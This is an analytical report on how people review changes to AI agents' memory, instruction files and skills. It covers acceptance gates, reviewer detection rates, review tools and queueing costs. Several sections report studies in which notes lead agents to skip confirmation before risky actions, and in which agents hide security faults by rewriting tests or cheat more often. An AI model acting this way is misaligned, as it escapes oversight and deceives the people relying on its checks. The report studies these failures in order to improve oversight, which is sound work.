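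The usual rule is to keep any edit that raises the average score, but a higher average can hide tasks that the edit broke. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tests with the old file and 61 with the new one, the new file may have fixed 11 tasks and broken 10 that used to work. In experiments reported in *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), edits accepted under this rule broke between 2.5% and 42.8% of the tasks the agent could already do, depending on the benchmark and the model.

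Another problem is that if a model proposes 50 edits and the software keeps the one with the best score, luck probably contributed to that score, and the edit may do worse on new tasks. Repeating the process fits the file more and more closely to the tests.

Wang and colleagues' stricter gate compares the two files task by task. Let $w$ be the number of tasks that only the new file solves, $\ell$ the number that only the old file solves, and $n_S$ the number that the old file solves in total. The gate accepts the new file only if

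$$w - \lambda\ell > 0, \qquad \ell/n_S \le \tau, \qquad P < \alpha$$

The weight $\lambda \ge 1$ makes a broken task count at least as much as a repaired one. The limit $\tau$ caps the share of working tasks that an edit may break. $P$ is the probability of a result at least this good if the edit brought no real improvement, and $\alpha$ is the highest value of $P$ the team will accept. With $\lambda = 1$, $P$ is the chance of at least $w$ heads in $w + \ell$ tosses of a fair coin. Eight repairs and no losses give $P = 0.004$, which is convincing. Five repairs and three losses give 0.36, and 11 repairs and 10 losses give 0.5.

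Across five benchmarks and four models, Wang and colleagues' gate broke fewer working tasks than the usual rule in 19 of 20 combinations and tied in the other. By rejecting more edits, it also produced better files, which led to the highest final score in all 20. On a set of mathematics problems, one model scored 49 with the gate and 34 with the usual rule.

Another safeguard is to reserve some tasks that neither the agent's learning nor the automated check uses. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) tested an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software. The agent learned from 98 tasks, a gate tested each round of new knowledge on 20 others, and the researchers reserved a further 40 for a final test. The gate accepted the first two rounds and rejected the third. The third round also did worse on the 40 reserved tasks, so the rejection was probably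 right.

The edits themselves may contain signs of cheating. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a separate model rejects an update if it copies test data into the instructions or adds too many worked examples. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) has a model compare the old and new versions of a skill and reject the new one if it drops or weakens useful rules without justification. This helps because tests reveal a missing rule only if one of them depends on it. An edit could delete "never call the production database directly" and still pass every test. A model that compares the texts might miss the deletion too, so a team should have a simple program confirm that its most important rules are still there.

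People also have to choose what the tests reward. If the score counts finished tasks, an entry such as "API tests are broken, ignore failures" might well raise it. *Self-Tuning Context* suggests that people write the principles and security requirements while the loop adjusts the details. It also warns that repeated rewriting can leave a file full of rules whose reasons nobody knows. A maintainer would then struggle to tell which rules are out of date, so the team should record the failure that led to each edit.

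### Approving a range of changes in advance

People can also approve a type of change once, together with the test that each later change must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses this approach for medical devices that contain AI. Such devices may need repeated adjustment, and a new application each time would be slow. The FDA issued guidance in December 2024 and revised it on August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review.

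A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell a medical device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts, which could be adapted to an AI system's memory, such as that of an agent that books appointments at a clinic.

| Part of the plan | For a medical device | For the booking agent's memory |
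|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | The modifications the manufacturer intends to make | New opening hours and phone numbers |
| Method | How it will develop, validate and introduce them | Software compares each new value with the clinic's official directory |
| Impact | An assessment of the effects of the changes | A wrong number could delay care, so staff can restore the old one at once |

Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that other changes may still need one. The manufacturer must also still meet labelling and quality control requirements. In the clinic, the plan would let the agent update a phone number overnight, but a note about which symptoms are urgent would go to a clinician.

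Memorywire learns what to approve by inferring a reviewer's wishes from past clicks. With a plan, people must instead state beforehand what may change and how software will test it. AWS's standing approvals also set limits in advance, but they don't necessarily include a test.

The approach suits memories with a narrow subject and a reliable source to check them against. It is much harder to apply to general lessons, because nobody can list in advance what an agent will learn. Under a plan that allowed "improvements based on experience", almost any change would pass. The FDA's guidance is also for companies that must answer to a regulator, while a software team could approve its own vague plan. Someone other than the people who run the agent should therefore review the plan and approve any later change to its scope or tests.

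## How well people judge a proposed change

The four views differ first on $d$, the share of bad changes that a reviewer catches. Prior approval makes sense only if $d$ is fairly high, and the case for automated checks rests partly on the belief that it is low. To catch a bad change, a reviewer has to read the proposal attentively and then work out from the text what the change would do. If reviewers read attentively half the time, and can spot the problem from the text in half of those cases, they catch a quarter of the bad changes. If they always read attentively, $d$ would rise to a half at most.

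### What a 93% acceptance rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the rate had risen to 97%, and Anthropic suggested that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the acceptance rate can't prove it, because most of the proposals may deserve approval.

Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 proposals, 30 of them bad. Each reviewer also turns down 50 good ones because they want something different.

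| | Attentive reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad proposals caught | 90% | 10% |
| Bad proposals rejected | 27 | 3 |
| Good proposals rejected | 50 | 50 |
| Acceptance rate | 92.3% | 94.7% |
| Bad proposals let through | 3 | 27 |

The inattentive reviewer lets through nine times as many bad proposals, yet both acceptance rates are close to 93%. With $p$ again as the share of proposals that are bad, and $r$ now as the share of good ones that the reviewer rejects, the acceptance rate is

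$$A = 1 - p\,d - (1-p)\,r$$

Catching every bad proposal instead of none lowers the acceptance rate $A$ by only $p$, the share of proposals that are bad, which is three percentage points here. A high acceptance rate proves inattention only if bad proposals are common. If 20% of proposals were bad, a reviewer who accepted 93% of all proposals would have caught at most seven of every 20 bad ones.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Attention alone doesn't explain the gap between plans and permission prompts, because a plan contains many choices and so gives users more to disagree with. A one-line memory that appears mid-task probably gets only a glance, as a permission prompt does, while a new rule in a pull request is closer to a plan.

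### Planting bad proposals

Researchers can measure $d$ directly by planting bad proposals. Anthropic did this with dangerous commands, and its paid testers rejected 13.6% of them. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers who got through that many prompts may have been hastier from the start, so repetition may not explain the whole drop.

At these detection rates, review would no longer be worth the time in the earlier example, where a reviewer caught two of three bad changes and each one-minute review saved four minutes of work on average. Each review would save about 49 seconds at a detection rate of 13.6% and 18 seconds at 5%, both less than the minute it takes. A person who approves by reflex spends less than a minute, but then the review does little except delay the change.

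People may judge memories better or worse than they judge commands. A bad note may be harder to spot because it can look like ordinary advice, while a dangerous command often looks dangerous. But someone who reviews five notes at the end of a session hasn't just clicked through 50 prompts. The drop over a session is a bigger problem for people who want approval of every change than for those who would ask only about shared instructions, because asking about every change produces the long run of prompts.

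### How experienced users supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping Claude in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

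Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is roughly what supporters of retrospective review hope for. But the comparison is between accounts at different stages, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start. Turns without approvals may also run longer, which leaves more time to interrupt them. Users catch mistakes in only some interruptions. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

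Users also have to notice something before they can step in, and a note like the one in the Redis example gives them nothing to interrupt. Experience at interrupting agents may therefore do little to help people review changes to an AI system's memory.

### Finding conflicts before accepting edits

Reviewers can use their attention better if software shows them where to look. *Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for adding a new fact or rule to a list such as an AI's memory. When the user enters the new item, a model searches the list for entries that may conflict with it. It marks clear conflicts in red and doubtful ones in pink, and gives a reason for each. The user can run only this check or have the model propose edits at the same time.

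In one example, a developer adds a rule to squash commits (combine several saved changes into one) before sharing them. The tool flags an older rule to keep each of the agent's commits focused on a single change.

Twelve people tried this tool, called SemanticCommit, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Canvas, where a user can edit a document or ask ChatGPT to change it. With each tool, they had 15 minutes to work three new items into a 30-item list. Six always checked for conflicts before letting SemanticCommit change anything, and five first had it propose edits and then reviewed them. In Canvas, most relied on asking ChatGPT to rewrite the whole document.

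| Average per task | SemanticCommit | Canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 5 min 41 s | 4 min 7 s |
| All edits | 5.83 | 3.5 |
| Edits the participant triggered one at a time | 4 | 0.65 |

Nine of the 12 participants said SemanticCommit gave them more control. Questionnaires after each task showed no significant difference in workload, even though SemanticCommit took longer and required people to resolve conflicts by hand. A study this small could have missed a moderate increase in workload.

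Eight participants said they wouldn't let an AI make changes without checking them, but participants sometimes trusted the tools without checking. Canvas missed every conflict in 18 cases, and participants accepted the result in nine of these without looking further. With SemanticCommit, five people skipped parts of the list that the tool hadn't marked.

People who rely on an automated aid tend to miss whatever it doesn't flag, an effect psychologists call automation bias. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research on the effect and warn that it could occur with their own memory tool. This is a problem for the view that people should handle only the exceptions, because reviewers who save time by relying on flags also learn to ignore everything else.

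Vaithilingam and colleagues responded by making their detector flag more possible conflicts. In technical tests it found 1.6 times as many of the true conflicts as a model that read the whole list at once, but it also raised more false alarms. Users in the pilot studies preferred this because they could dismiss a false alarm with a quick look, whereas they considered a missed conflict catastrophic. This balance seems right for a list of 30 items, but in a store of several thousand, the false alarms could use up the attention that the tool is meant to save.

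### Whether the agent followed a memory

Long files are hard to supervise even without a misleading aid. Before building MemoSync, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents and reviewed their logs and instruction files with them. As these files grew, 11 of the 12 rarely read them in full and couldn't tell which rules the agent followed. Ten looked at agent-written code only when the results were wrong. One developer opened the memory list of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found over a thousand lines.

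MemoSync asks the developer to approve each memory before saving it. Before each turn, it lists the memories the agent will receive, with a sentence on how the agent should use each one. The agent cites memories as it works, and the developer can stop it if a citation looks wrong. Afterwards, a model reads the whole exchange in a separate copy of the conversation and gives each memory one of four verdicts: it shaped the work, the agent violated it, it didn't apply, or it had no visible effect.

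In the researchers' example, a project rule says to store prices as whole cents. The agent charges a test order of $12.50 as 12.5 instead of 1250, without mentioning the rule. The audit marks the rule as violated and points to the line. The developer can then require that the agent be given the rule on the next turn.

Zhang and colleagues tested MemoSync with 132 people, each of whom built two rental websites with a coding agent over four sessions. A third used MemoSync, a third used an agent that saved memories without review, and the rest shared an editable text file with the agent.

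| Average | Unreviewed memory | Shared file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding tasks | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy about what the agent had stored | 87.1% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| Match between stored content and what the person wanted | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |
| Times the person inspected memory | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |

The people with the shared file knew its contents least well, even though they could read all of it, so giving reviewers access to the text is not enough. MemoSync users also judged more accurately whether the agent had applied a memory. They made about ten times as many inspections but reported no more workload than the others.

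This is the best evidence so far that people can review memory closely without finding it a burden, but it doesn't isolate the effect of approval. MemoSync also chose memories for each turn and adapted them between projects, while the unreviewed system could hold only 50 entries. MemoSync already led in task scores in the first session. Its users correctly judged a memory's scope (the session, the project or all their work) only 76% of the time. A reviewer who misjudges scope may approve a personal habit as a project rule.

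Neither the researchers nor Vaithilingam and colleagues planted false proposals and counted how many people approved them. Their two studies come closest to directly testing memory approval, but neither gives a value for $d$.

Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One left the agent working while they wrote a paper, and came back to find that the audit had flagged a memory the agent hadn't followed. They said they would have missed it in their old workflow. Several wanted fewer confirmations, for instance when they had just stated a preference. All 12 developers in the earlier interviews had asked for confirmation before every write, so people may want less of it once they have to respond to each request.

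An audit like this tests whether the agent followed a memory. If an agent follows "API tests are broken, ignore failures", the correct audit result is that the memory shaped the work, but a person still has to notice that the work is worse.

### Why careful reading can fail

Even an attentive reviewer may misjudge what a note will do. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested how well a note's wording predicts its effects. They gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In a new session with the note loaded, the agent then got one of 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as a large payment, where it should have stopped to check.

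Without memory, two Claude models acted unsafely in under 1% of cases. With the notes in memory, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. Notes from coding chores led to unsafe actions about as often in everyday tasks as in coding tasks.

The researchers distinguish two errors. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the user's original wish applies, $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ those that the note's wording covers, and $\mathrm{sc}_\pi(m)$ those in which the agent acts on the note. The two errors are then

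$$\mathrm{sc}(m)\setminus\mathrm{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{sc}_\pi(m)\setminus\mathrm{sc}(m)\neq\emptyset$$

Some notes cover more than the user meant. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the note with the user's own words. When a model compared 599 notes with the original instructions, it rated 93% of the notes as broader. One note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A reviewer could have limited it to the clean-up the user was discussing.

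In the second case, the agent goes beyond what the note says, so reading the note won't reveal the problem. When the researchers supplied the raw transcript instead of a note, unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60%, even though nothing had broadened the user's words. Ratings of how broad a note was also didn't consistently predict how much harm it did, and Liang and colleagues conclude that auditing the text alone is not enough. Narrower wording should still help, since notes usually did more harm than transcripts.

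Good evidence can also mislead a reviewer. In another experiment, agents repaired tests that had fallen behind a deliberate change in the code. Many wrote a note that when a test disagrees with the code, the agent should update the test. That was right in all ten repairs. The researchers then gave the agents cases where the test was correct and the code had a fault, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. In the 27 cases involving security, three of the models hid the fault by changing the test 77% to 80% of the time, compared with at most 15% without memory. A reviewer who had seen only the ten correct repairs would have had good reason to approve the note.

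Liang and colleagues designed these tasks to expose harm and ran them mostly on Claude models, so the rates don't describe everyday use. The effect also varies between models. On a separate test of cheating, notes raised Opus 4.8's rate from 29% to 74%, but raised the stronger Fable 5's rate only from 18% to 19%. A reviewer who knows how one model responds to a note may therefore misjudge how another will respond.

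The effect of a memory may depend on when the agent sees it as well as on its wording. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) keeps a passage of memory the same and varies whether the agent can see it only at the first step, at every step, or only after several actions. Plausible but wrong guidance does harm if the agent adopts it and fails to recover later. A reviewer can read the guidance in a diff but can't tell from the diff how likely the agent is to recover.

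The practical way to judge an important change is to test it. A team can run the agent with and without the new line on a few tasks, including some where following it would be a mistake, and show the reviewer both results next to the diff. This is practical for a rule in AGENTS.md but too much work for every private note.

### When a note hides its source

The wording of a note can also give it more authority than it deserves. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines suggestions from two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, that the user never acknowledged. When such a suggestion got into memory, the agents recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. For example, if an agent suggests weekly backups and the user changes the subject, the proposed memory might still read "User wants weekly backups". The user might spot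 the mistake, but a maintainer reviewing the memory for a team would have no reason to object.

Repetition can mislead reviewers in a similar way. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) points out that several agents may report the same thing because they copied it from one another or worked from the same prompt. A reviewer may mistake five such reports for five separate observations. An approval screen should therefore show the passage each proposal is based on and who wrote it.

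### Who wrote the instructions

Several experiments from 2026 compare instructions written by people with instructions written by models, but they may not show how well people review changes. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written an instruction file. Each agent worked without a file, with a model-generated file, and with the developers' file. Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated ones lowered it by 2%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was ($p = 0.038$).

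The agents generally followed the files. They used a Python tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, and costs rose by about a fifth. So a reviewer could correctly predict that an agent will follow a line but wrongly expect the line to help. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a later experiment with two agents, also found no effect on success. The agents failed because they couldn't write the code, which no description of the project would have fixed.

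Skills show a larger gap. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks. Skills prepared by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. In three of the combinations, agents also wrote their own skills before starting. These skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points, while the prepared skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points in those three. The benchmark probably somewhat overstates the benefit of skills, because it excludes tasks on which they made no measurable difference.

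All of these experiments compare authors, and none has a group in which a person reads a model's draft and then accepts, edits or rejects it, so they can't show how much a reviewer adds. Li and colleagues' explanation of the poor results suggests that the gain from review might be limited. Some agents never found the skills they had written, some spent effort on writing that they needed for the task, and some wrote skills that were wrong but sounded confident. A reviewer could correct the errors and perhaps improve a description so that the agent finds the skill, but couldn't recover the effort spent on writing. To match the prepared skills, the reviewer would also have to supply knowledge that the model lacked, as the domain owner did in Snowflake's example.

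Skills written by experts don't always help either. *SoK* (2026), a survey covering an earlier version of the benchmark, reports that skills made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks. The largest drop was 39.3 points, on a task the agent already did well, where the skill gave it conflicting guidance.

### Two harmless notes and one bad action

Reviewers usually see one proposal at a time, but an agent may act on several notes together. For example, in March an agent proposes the note "Files in the exports folder can be deleted without asking". The folder holds only scratch copies, so a maintainer approves it. In June, another agent proposes "Save finished customer reports in the exports folder, where the sales team collects them". This is also reasonable, and a different maintainer approves it. When someone asks an agent to free disk space in July, it may delete the customer reports without asking.

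| Notes in memory | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Neither | Asks before deleting anything |
| March note only | Deletes scratch copies that nobody needs |
| June note only | Finds the reports and asks before deleting them |
| Both | Deletes the customer reports without asking |

Both maintainers read carefully and judged correctly. The March note became dangerous in June, when nobody was reviewing it. A tool that looks for contradictions might miss the problem too, because the two notes don't contradict each other. It would have to check whether the new note makes an old one unsafe. Searching for the folder's name would work here, but it would have failed if the March note had said "scratch files" instead.

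The number of combinations also grows quickly. In a store of 200 notes, a reviewer would have to compare each new note with 200 others. The store already contains 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. No person will check these, and an automated check can cover only the combinations that a search returns.

Extra text can do harm even when no two pieces of it are dangerous together. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents did worse on SkillsBench tasks when irrelevant skills were included alongside the useful ones. So a reviewer who approves a skill because it can't hurt may be wrong.

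Better wording would have prevented the July accident or made it less likely. If the March note had said "Scratch copies in the exports folder can be deleted without asking", the permission wouldn't have covered the reports. Reviewers can ask for the reason behind any permission and write it into the text as a condition. Liang and colleagues found that agents sometimes go beyond such conditions, so a team should also use software that requires confirmation before deletions. When a team tests a new note, it should load the whole store, since testing the June note alone would not have revealed the problem.

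## What review costs in time and delay

Reviewing changes takes the reviewer's time and delays the good ones. Munirathinam measured a median of 37.8 milliseconds for software to store a note on a laptop. If a person takes 30 seconds to read the note first, the review takes about 800 times as long as storing it.

### How much there is to read

Suppose a company has 50 engineers, each running 20 agent sessions a day, and an average session produces 1.5 proposed changes to memory. That makes 1,500 proposals a day. At 30 seconds each, reading them takes 12.5 hours, more than one person's working day. If each engineer reviews the proposals from their own sessions, each spends 15 minutes a day on 30 proposals.

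The second arrangement is easier to staff, and each engineer still remembers the work. But nobody else reads the notes, so an engineer's misunderstanding can go straight into the system's memory.

Thirty seconds is enough to read a sentence and compare it with what the reviewer already knows, but not to open the session log and find out whether Redis was running. If one proposal in ten needs five minutes of such checking, the total rises from 12.5 hours to almost 24.

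The number of proposals can also grow much faster than the number of reviewers. OpenAI recently cut the computing needed to run ChatGPT's background memory for free users by a factor of about five, while people read no faster than before. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a way to govern AI output in fields where mistakes have severe consequences. It shows that if an institution caps its total review time and demand keeps growing at a steady rate, either the share that people review shrinks towards zero or the backlog grows without limit. If proposals doubled every year and the number of reviewers stayed the same, a company that reads every proposal today could read half of them next year and an eighth in three years.

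### Why a busy queue is slow

A reviewer who can just keep up with the average load will still leave proposals waiting, because proposals arrive unevenly. The simplest model of a queue shows by how much. It assumes one reviewer who takes proposals in order, proposals that arrive at random but at a constant average rate, and review times that vary at random around a constant average (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution). If the reviewer can handle $k$ proposals an hour and $a$ arrive, the average time from arrival to decision, in hours, is

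$$W = \frac{1}{k-a}$$

At 30 seconds each, $k$ is 120.

| Arrivals per hour | Average time to a decision | Proposals waiting or under review, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 minutes | 5 |
| 115 | 12 minutes | 23 |
| 119 | 1 hour | 119 |
| 120 or more | Never settles | Keeps growing |

Going from 100 arrivals an hour to 115 adds 15% to the work but quadruples the wait. In the example with 1,500 proposals, about 188 arrive each hour of an eight-hour day, so a single reviewer would finish the first day with 540 unread. If two reviewers split the work evenly, each proposal would take a little over two minutes, including the wait.

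Real review times probably vary more than the simple model assumes, because most notes are trivial and a few need an investigation. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula to study people who check AI-generated work. The average wait before a review begins is

$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+s^2/m^2}{2}\cdot m$$

where $\rho = a/k$ is the share of the reviewer's time in use, $m$ is the average review time and $s$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much review times vary. With 100 arrivals an hour, the simple model gives a wait of 2.5 minutes before a review starts. Now suppose one note in 50 takes ten minutes and the rest take about 18 seconds. The average is still 30 seconds, but the wait rises to more than ten minutes. Moving the slow cases to a separate list, or to another person, would therefore help everyone else. Arrivals in bursts, such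 as when a whole team ends its sessions before lunch, make the wait longer still.

Mistakes that a reviewer misses can also create repair work for the same people. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, doing a task by hand takes an hour on average. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that later needs a long repair, which brings the average to 51 minutes. Tasks still wait longer than they would with manual work, unless the manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time. A team that measures only how quickly it approves notes would miss this effect, because approval times don't include the repairs.

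A long queue may lower the quality of review too. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer reads a draft closely only if the chance that it contains an error is above

$$\pi^\star = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

Here $K$ is the loss from a missed error, $\kappa$ measures how quickly reading removes errors, and $\theta$ is the loss from using the reviewer's time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. As the queue grows, $\theta$ rises, and a sensible reviewer lets more drafts through unread. In one calculation, riskier drafts became more common and took longer to check, and the threshold for reading a draft rose from about an 11% chance of error to 33%. The reviewer was then skipping drafts with a one-in-four chance of an error. These results come from a model with chosen inputs, and nobody has observed them in memory review. But they give a reason other than boredom to expect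 the detection rate $d$ to fall under pressure.

### Nights, weekends and holidays

The formulas assume that the reviewer is always at work. A person who works from nine to five on weekdays is available for 40 of the week's 168 hours. If agents propose changes evenly through the week, day and night, the average proposal waits about 15 hours, even if the reviewer answers instantly while at work. A change proposed just after five on Friday waits 64 hours.

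The backlog also takes a long time to clear. Suppose 100 proposals arrive per working hour, the reviewer can handle 120, and agents have left 80 more overnight. The backlog shrinks by only 20 an hour, so it lasts until about one in the afternoon. If the reviewer takes a day off and nobody fills in, 800 proposals pile up and take 40 working hours to clear, so one day off causes a week of delays. A review gate needs a deputy reviewer, or much more spare capacity than the average load would require.

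Not every hour of waiting matters. If no agent would have used the note overnight, holding it until morning costs nothing.

### When a review is worth it

The earlier formulas left out the cost of waiting. To include it, compare approving a change beforehand with letting it take effect at once. The change is bad with probability $p$, the reviewer catches a bad one with probability $d$, and catching it avoids a loss $L$, so the average saving is $pdL$. The reviewer's time costs $c$ whether the change is good or bad. A good change, which has probability $1-p$, waits $w$ hours and would have been worth $v$ in each of them. The reviewer also wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the good changes, and each rejection loses the value $V$ that the change would have had after the wait. The expected gain from reviewing one change is

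$$G = p\,d\,L - c - (1-p)(v\,w + f\,V)$$

The letter $c$ now stands for the reviewer's cost, which was $t$ before, and $L$ now stands for the number of misled tasks multiplied by the cost of each.

Take $p=0.05$, $d=0.6$, $L=200$, $c=0.5$, $v=1$, $w=4$, $f=0.02$ and $V=20$, with all values in minutes of work. The loss of 200 matches the earlier example of a note that misleads an agent 20 times and wastes ten minutes each time. Then

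$$G = 6 - 0.5 - 0.95\,(4 + 0.4) = 1.32$$

so each review gains about 1.3 minutes. If the wait doubles to eight hours, the result is a loss of about 2.5 minutes, although the reviewer is just as careful and the changes are just as risky.

$L$ should include only the loss that people couldn't recover if they found the mistake later. If they could undo half of the damage, after counting the time spent undoing it, approval beforehand would save only the other 100 minutes.

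| Wait for approval | None of the loss can be undone later | Half can be undone later |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gain of 5.1 minutes | Gain of 2.1 minutes |
| 4 hours | Gain of 1.3 | Loss of 1.7 |
| 8 hours | Loss of 2.5 | Loss of 5.5 |

Prior approval is worth the delay only if the wait is under 5.4 hours when the damage is irreversible, or under 2.2 hours when half of it is reversible. It is therefore harder to justify when rollback works well, and may not be justified at all when the review queue is slow.

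In this example, a four-hour delay wastes 3.8 minutes per change and reading takes half a minute, so hurrying the reviewer saves little. Halving the reading time saves a quarter of a minute per change, and a 2.5 percentage point drop in detection would cancel that saving. Faster reading helps much more when the queue is nearly full, because it also shortens the wait. With a four-hour wait, the reviewer has to catch at least 47% of the bad changes for review to save more time than it uses. That is a far higher share than Anthropic's testers caught when the company planted dangerous commands.

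Under this formula, the number of people who use a shared instruction easily justifies the time spent reading it, but doesn't by itself justify a long delay. A rule that forty developers use does forty times the damage if it is wrong and forty times as much good if it is right, so $L$, $v$ and $V$ all rise together. With the numbers above, reviewing the rule gains 72 minutes if the wait is four hours and loses 80 minutes if it is eight. A long delay is justified only if the harm grows faster than the benefit, as it does when a mistake reaches customers or nobody can reverse it.

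The note in the example is fairly important. Most of a team's daily proposals would matter far less, whether good or bad. A preference for British spelling has a $v$ close to zero, so it can wait for days, but its $L$ may be too small to justify even half a minute of reading.

### What OpenAI's memory scores measure

The value of getting a good change sooner is the hardest number to estimate. OpenAI has compared the 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT's memory, and the large improvements might seem to show what people lose by requiring approval.

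OpenAI tested each on three abilities. The first was recall, which required ChatGPT to use a fact about the user, such as which camera they own when they ask for compatible equipment. The second was following preferences the user had stated, such as by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The third was staying current, which OpenAI tested with questions whose right answer changes over time.

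| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% (less certain) | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The Decoder reported the recall scores for all three years and the 2024 score for preferences. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* (2026) and Arora's *ChatGPT can now remember better* (2026) give matching scores for 2025 and 2026 on all three tests. The 9.4% comes from AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* (2026), which also wrongly states that OpenAI published no 2025 score for that test.

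The systems compared used a list of saved notes in 2024, a mix of saved notes and automatic synthesis in 2025, and automatic synthesis in 2026. None of them held changes for approval. The 2024 system did badly at least partly because many useful facts were never added to its list, and the chat model itself may have changed between versions. The 41-point gain in recall therefore doesn't show how much an approval step would reduce accuracy.

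OpenAI could measure the effects of review and delay by running the new system on the same chats with changes taking effect at once, after a fixed delay, or only when users approve them. A delay would probably lower the score for staying current the most. If a user flies home from Singapore on Sunday and approves the update on Thursday, ChatGPT may keep recommending restaurants in Singapore for four days. Many users might never open the list of pending changes, and the system would then stop updating what it remembers about them.

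### Reviewing in batches

A reviewer who handles each proposal as it appears has to stop other work every time. Reviewing proposals in batches reduces the interruptions but makes proposals wait longer. Suppose one engineer gets 30 proposals over an eight-hour day, each with the values in the worked example, and every interruption takes two minutes on top of the reading.

| When the engineer reviews | Proposals per sitting | Average wait | Reviewer's time per proposal | Gain per proposal |
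|---|---|---|---|---|
| As each one arrives | 1 | None | 2.5 minutes | 3.1 minutes |
| Every hour | About 4 | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 4.1 minutes |
| Every four hours | 15 | 2 hours | 38 seconds | 3.1 minutes |
| At the end of the day | 30 | 4 hours | 34 seconds | 1.3 minutes |

Hourly review works best here. Review at the end of the day works worst, although it takes the least of the engineer's time. Longer intervals would be better for minor notes, where an hour's delay does almost no harm. The end of a session is a natural time for review, because the engineer is changing tasks anyway.

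A batch also puts related proposals side by side. If four sessions have each proposed a note about starting Redis, the engineer can keep the best one and may notice that one contradicts the others. But the table is accurate only if people read the thirtieth proposal as carefully as the first, which is unlikely with a long list and an "approve all" button. Small batches on one subject reduce the risk of careless review.

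### Reviewing a sample

A company can also read only some of the changes, which saves time but stops few bad ones. If it picks 10% of the 1,500 at random, the reading takes 75 minutes instead of 12.5 hours, and the other changes take effect without delay. Suppose 5% of the changes, or 75 a day, are bad. A reviewer who catches 60% of the bad changes they read would stop 45 by reading everything, but only four or five by reading the sample.

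A sample is much better for measuring quality, as long as the company allows for errors that the reviewer misses. If 5% of the sampled changes contain errors and the reviewer catches 60% of them, the observed error rate will be about 3%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents work together, recommends inserting known errors into the approval stream and measuring the share that reviewers catch. Dividing the observed error rate by that share gives a fairer estimate, which here is 3% divided by 0.6, or 5%. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, and software has to remove any that a reviewer approves.

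A company can sample riskier changes at a higher rate. It could read every note that lets an agent skip a check, a fifth of those that reach a whole team, and one in a hundred that record a personal preference. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that someone trying to get past the reviewers can aim just below a fixed cut-off. Random checks at every level of risk make this harder, but reviewers would catch more ordinary mistakes if they spent that time elsewhere.

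Memorywire's learned approvals also reduce what people read, but they must require many consistent decisions. If 5% of changes of a given kind are bad, even a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of seeing 20 good ones in a row. That chance doesn't fall below 5% until the run reaches about 60. If a kind of change is so rare that reaching 60 takes months, a learned approval for it would save little reading.

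### Using a note before approval

An agent could use a pending note for the rest of the session in which it wrote the note, while software keeps the note out of every other session. For example, an agent that has just learned to start Redis would run the tests properly all afternoon, but a colleague's agent would receive the note only after someone approved it.

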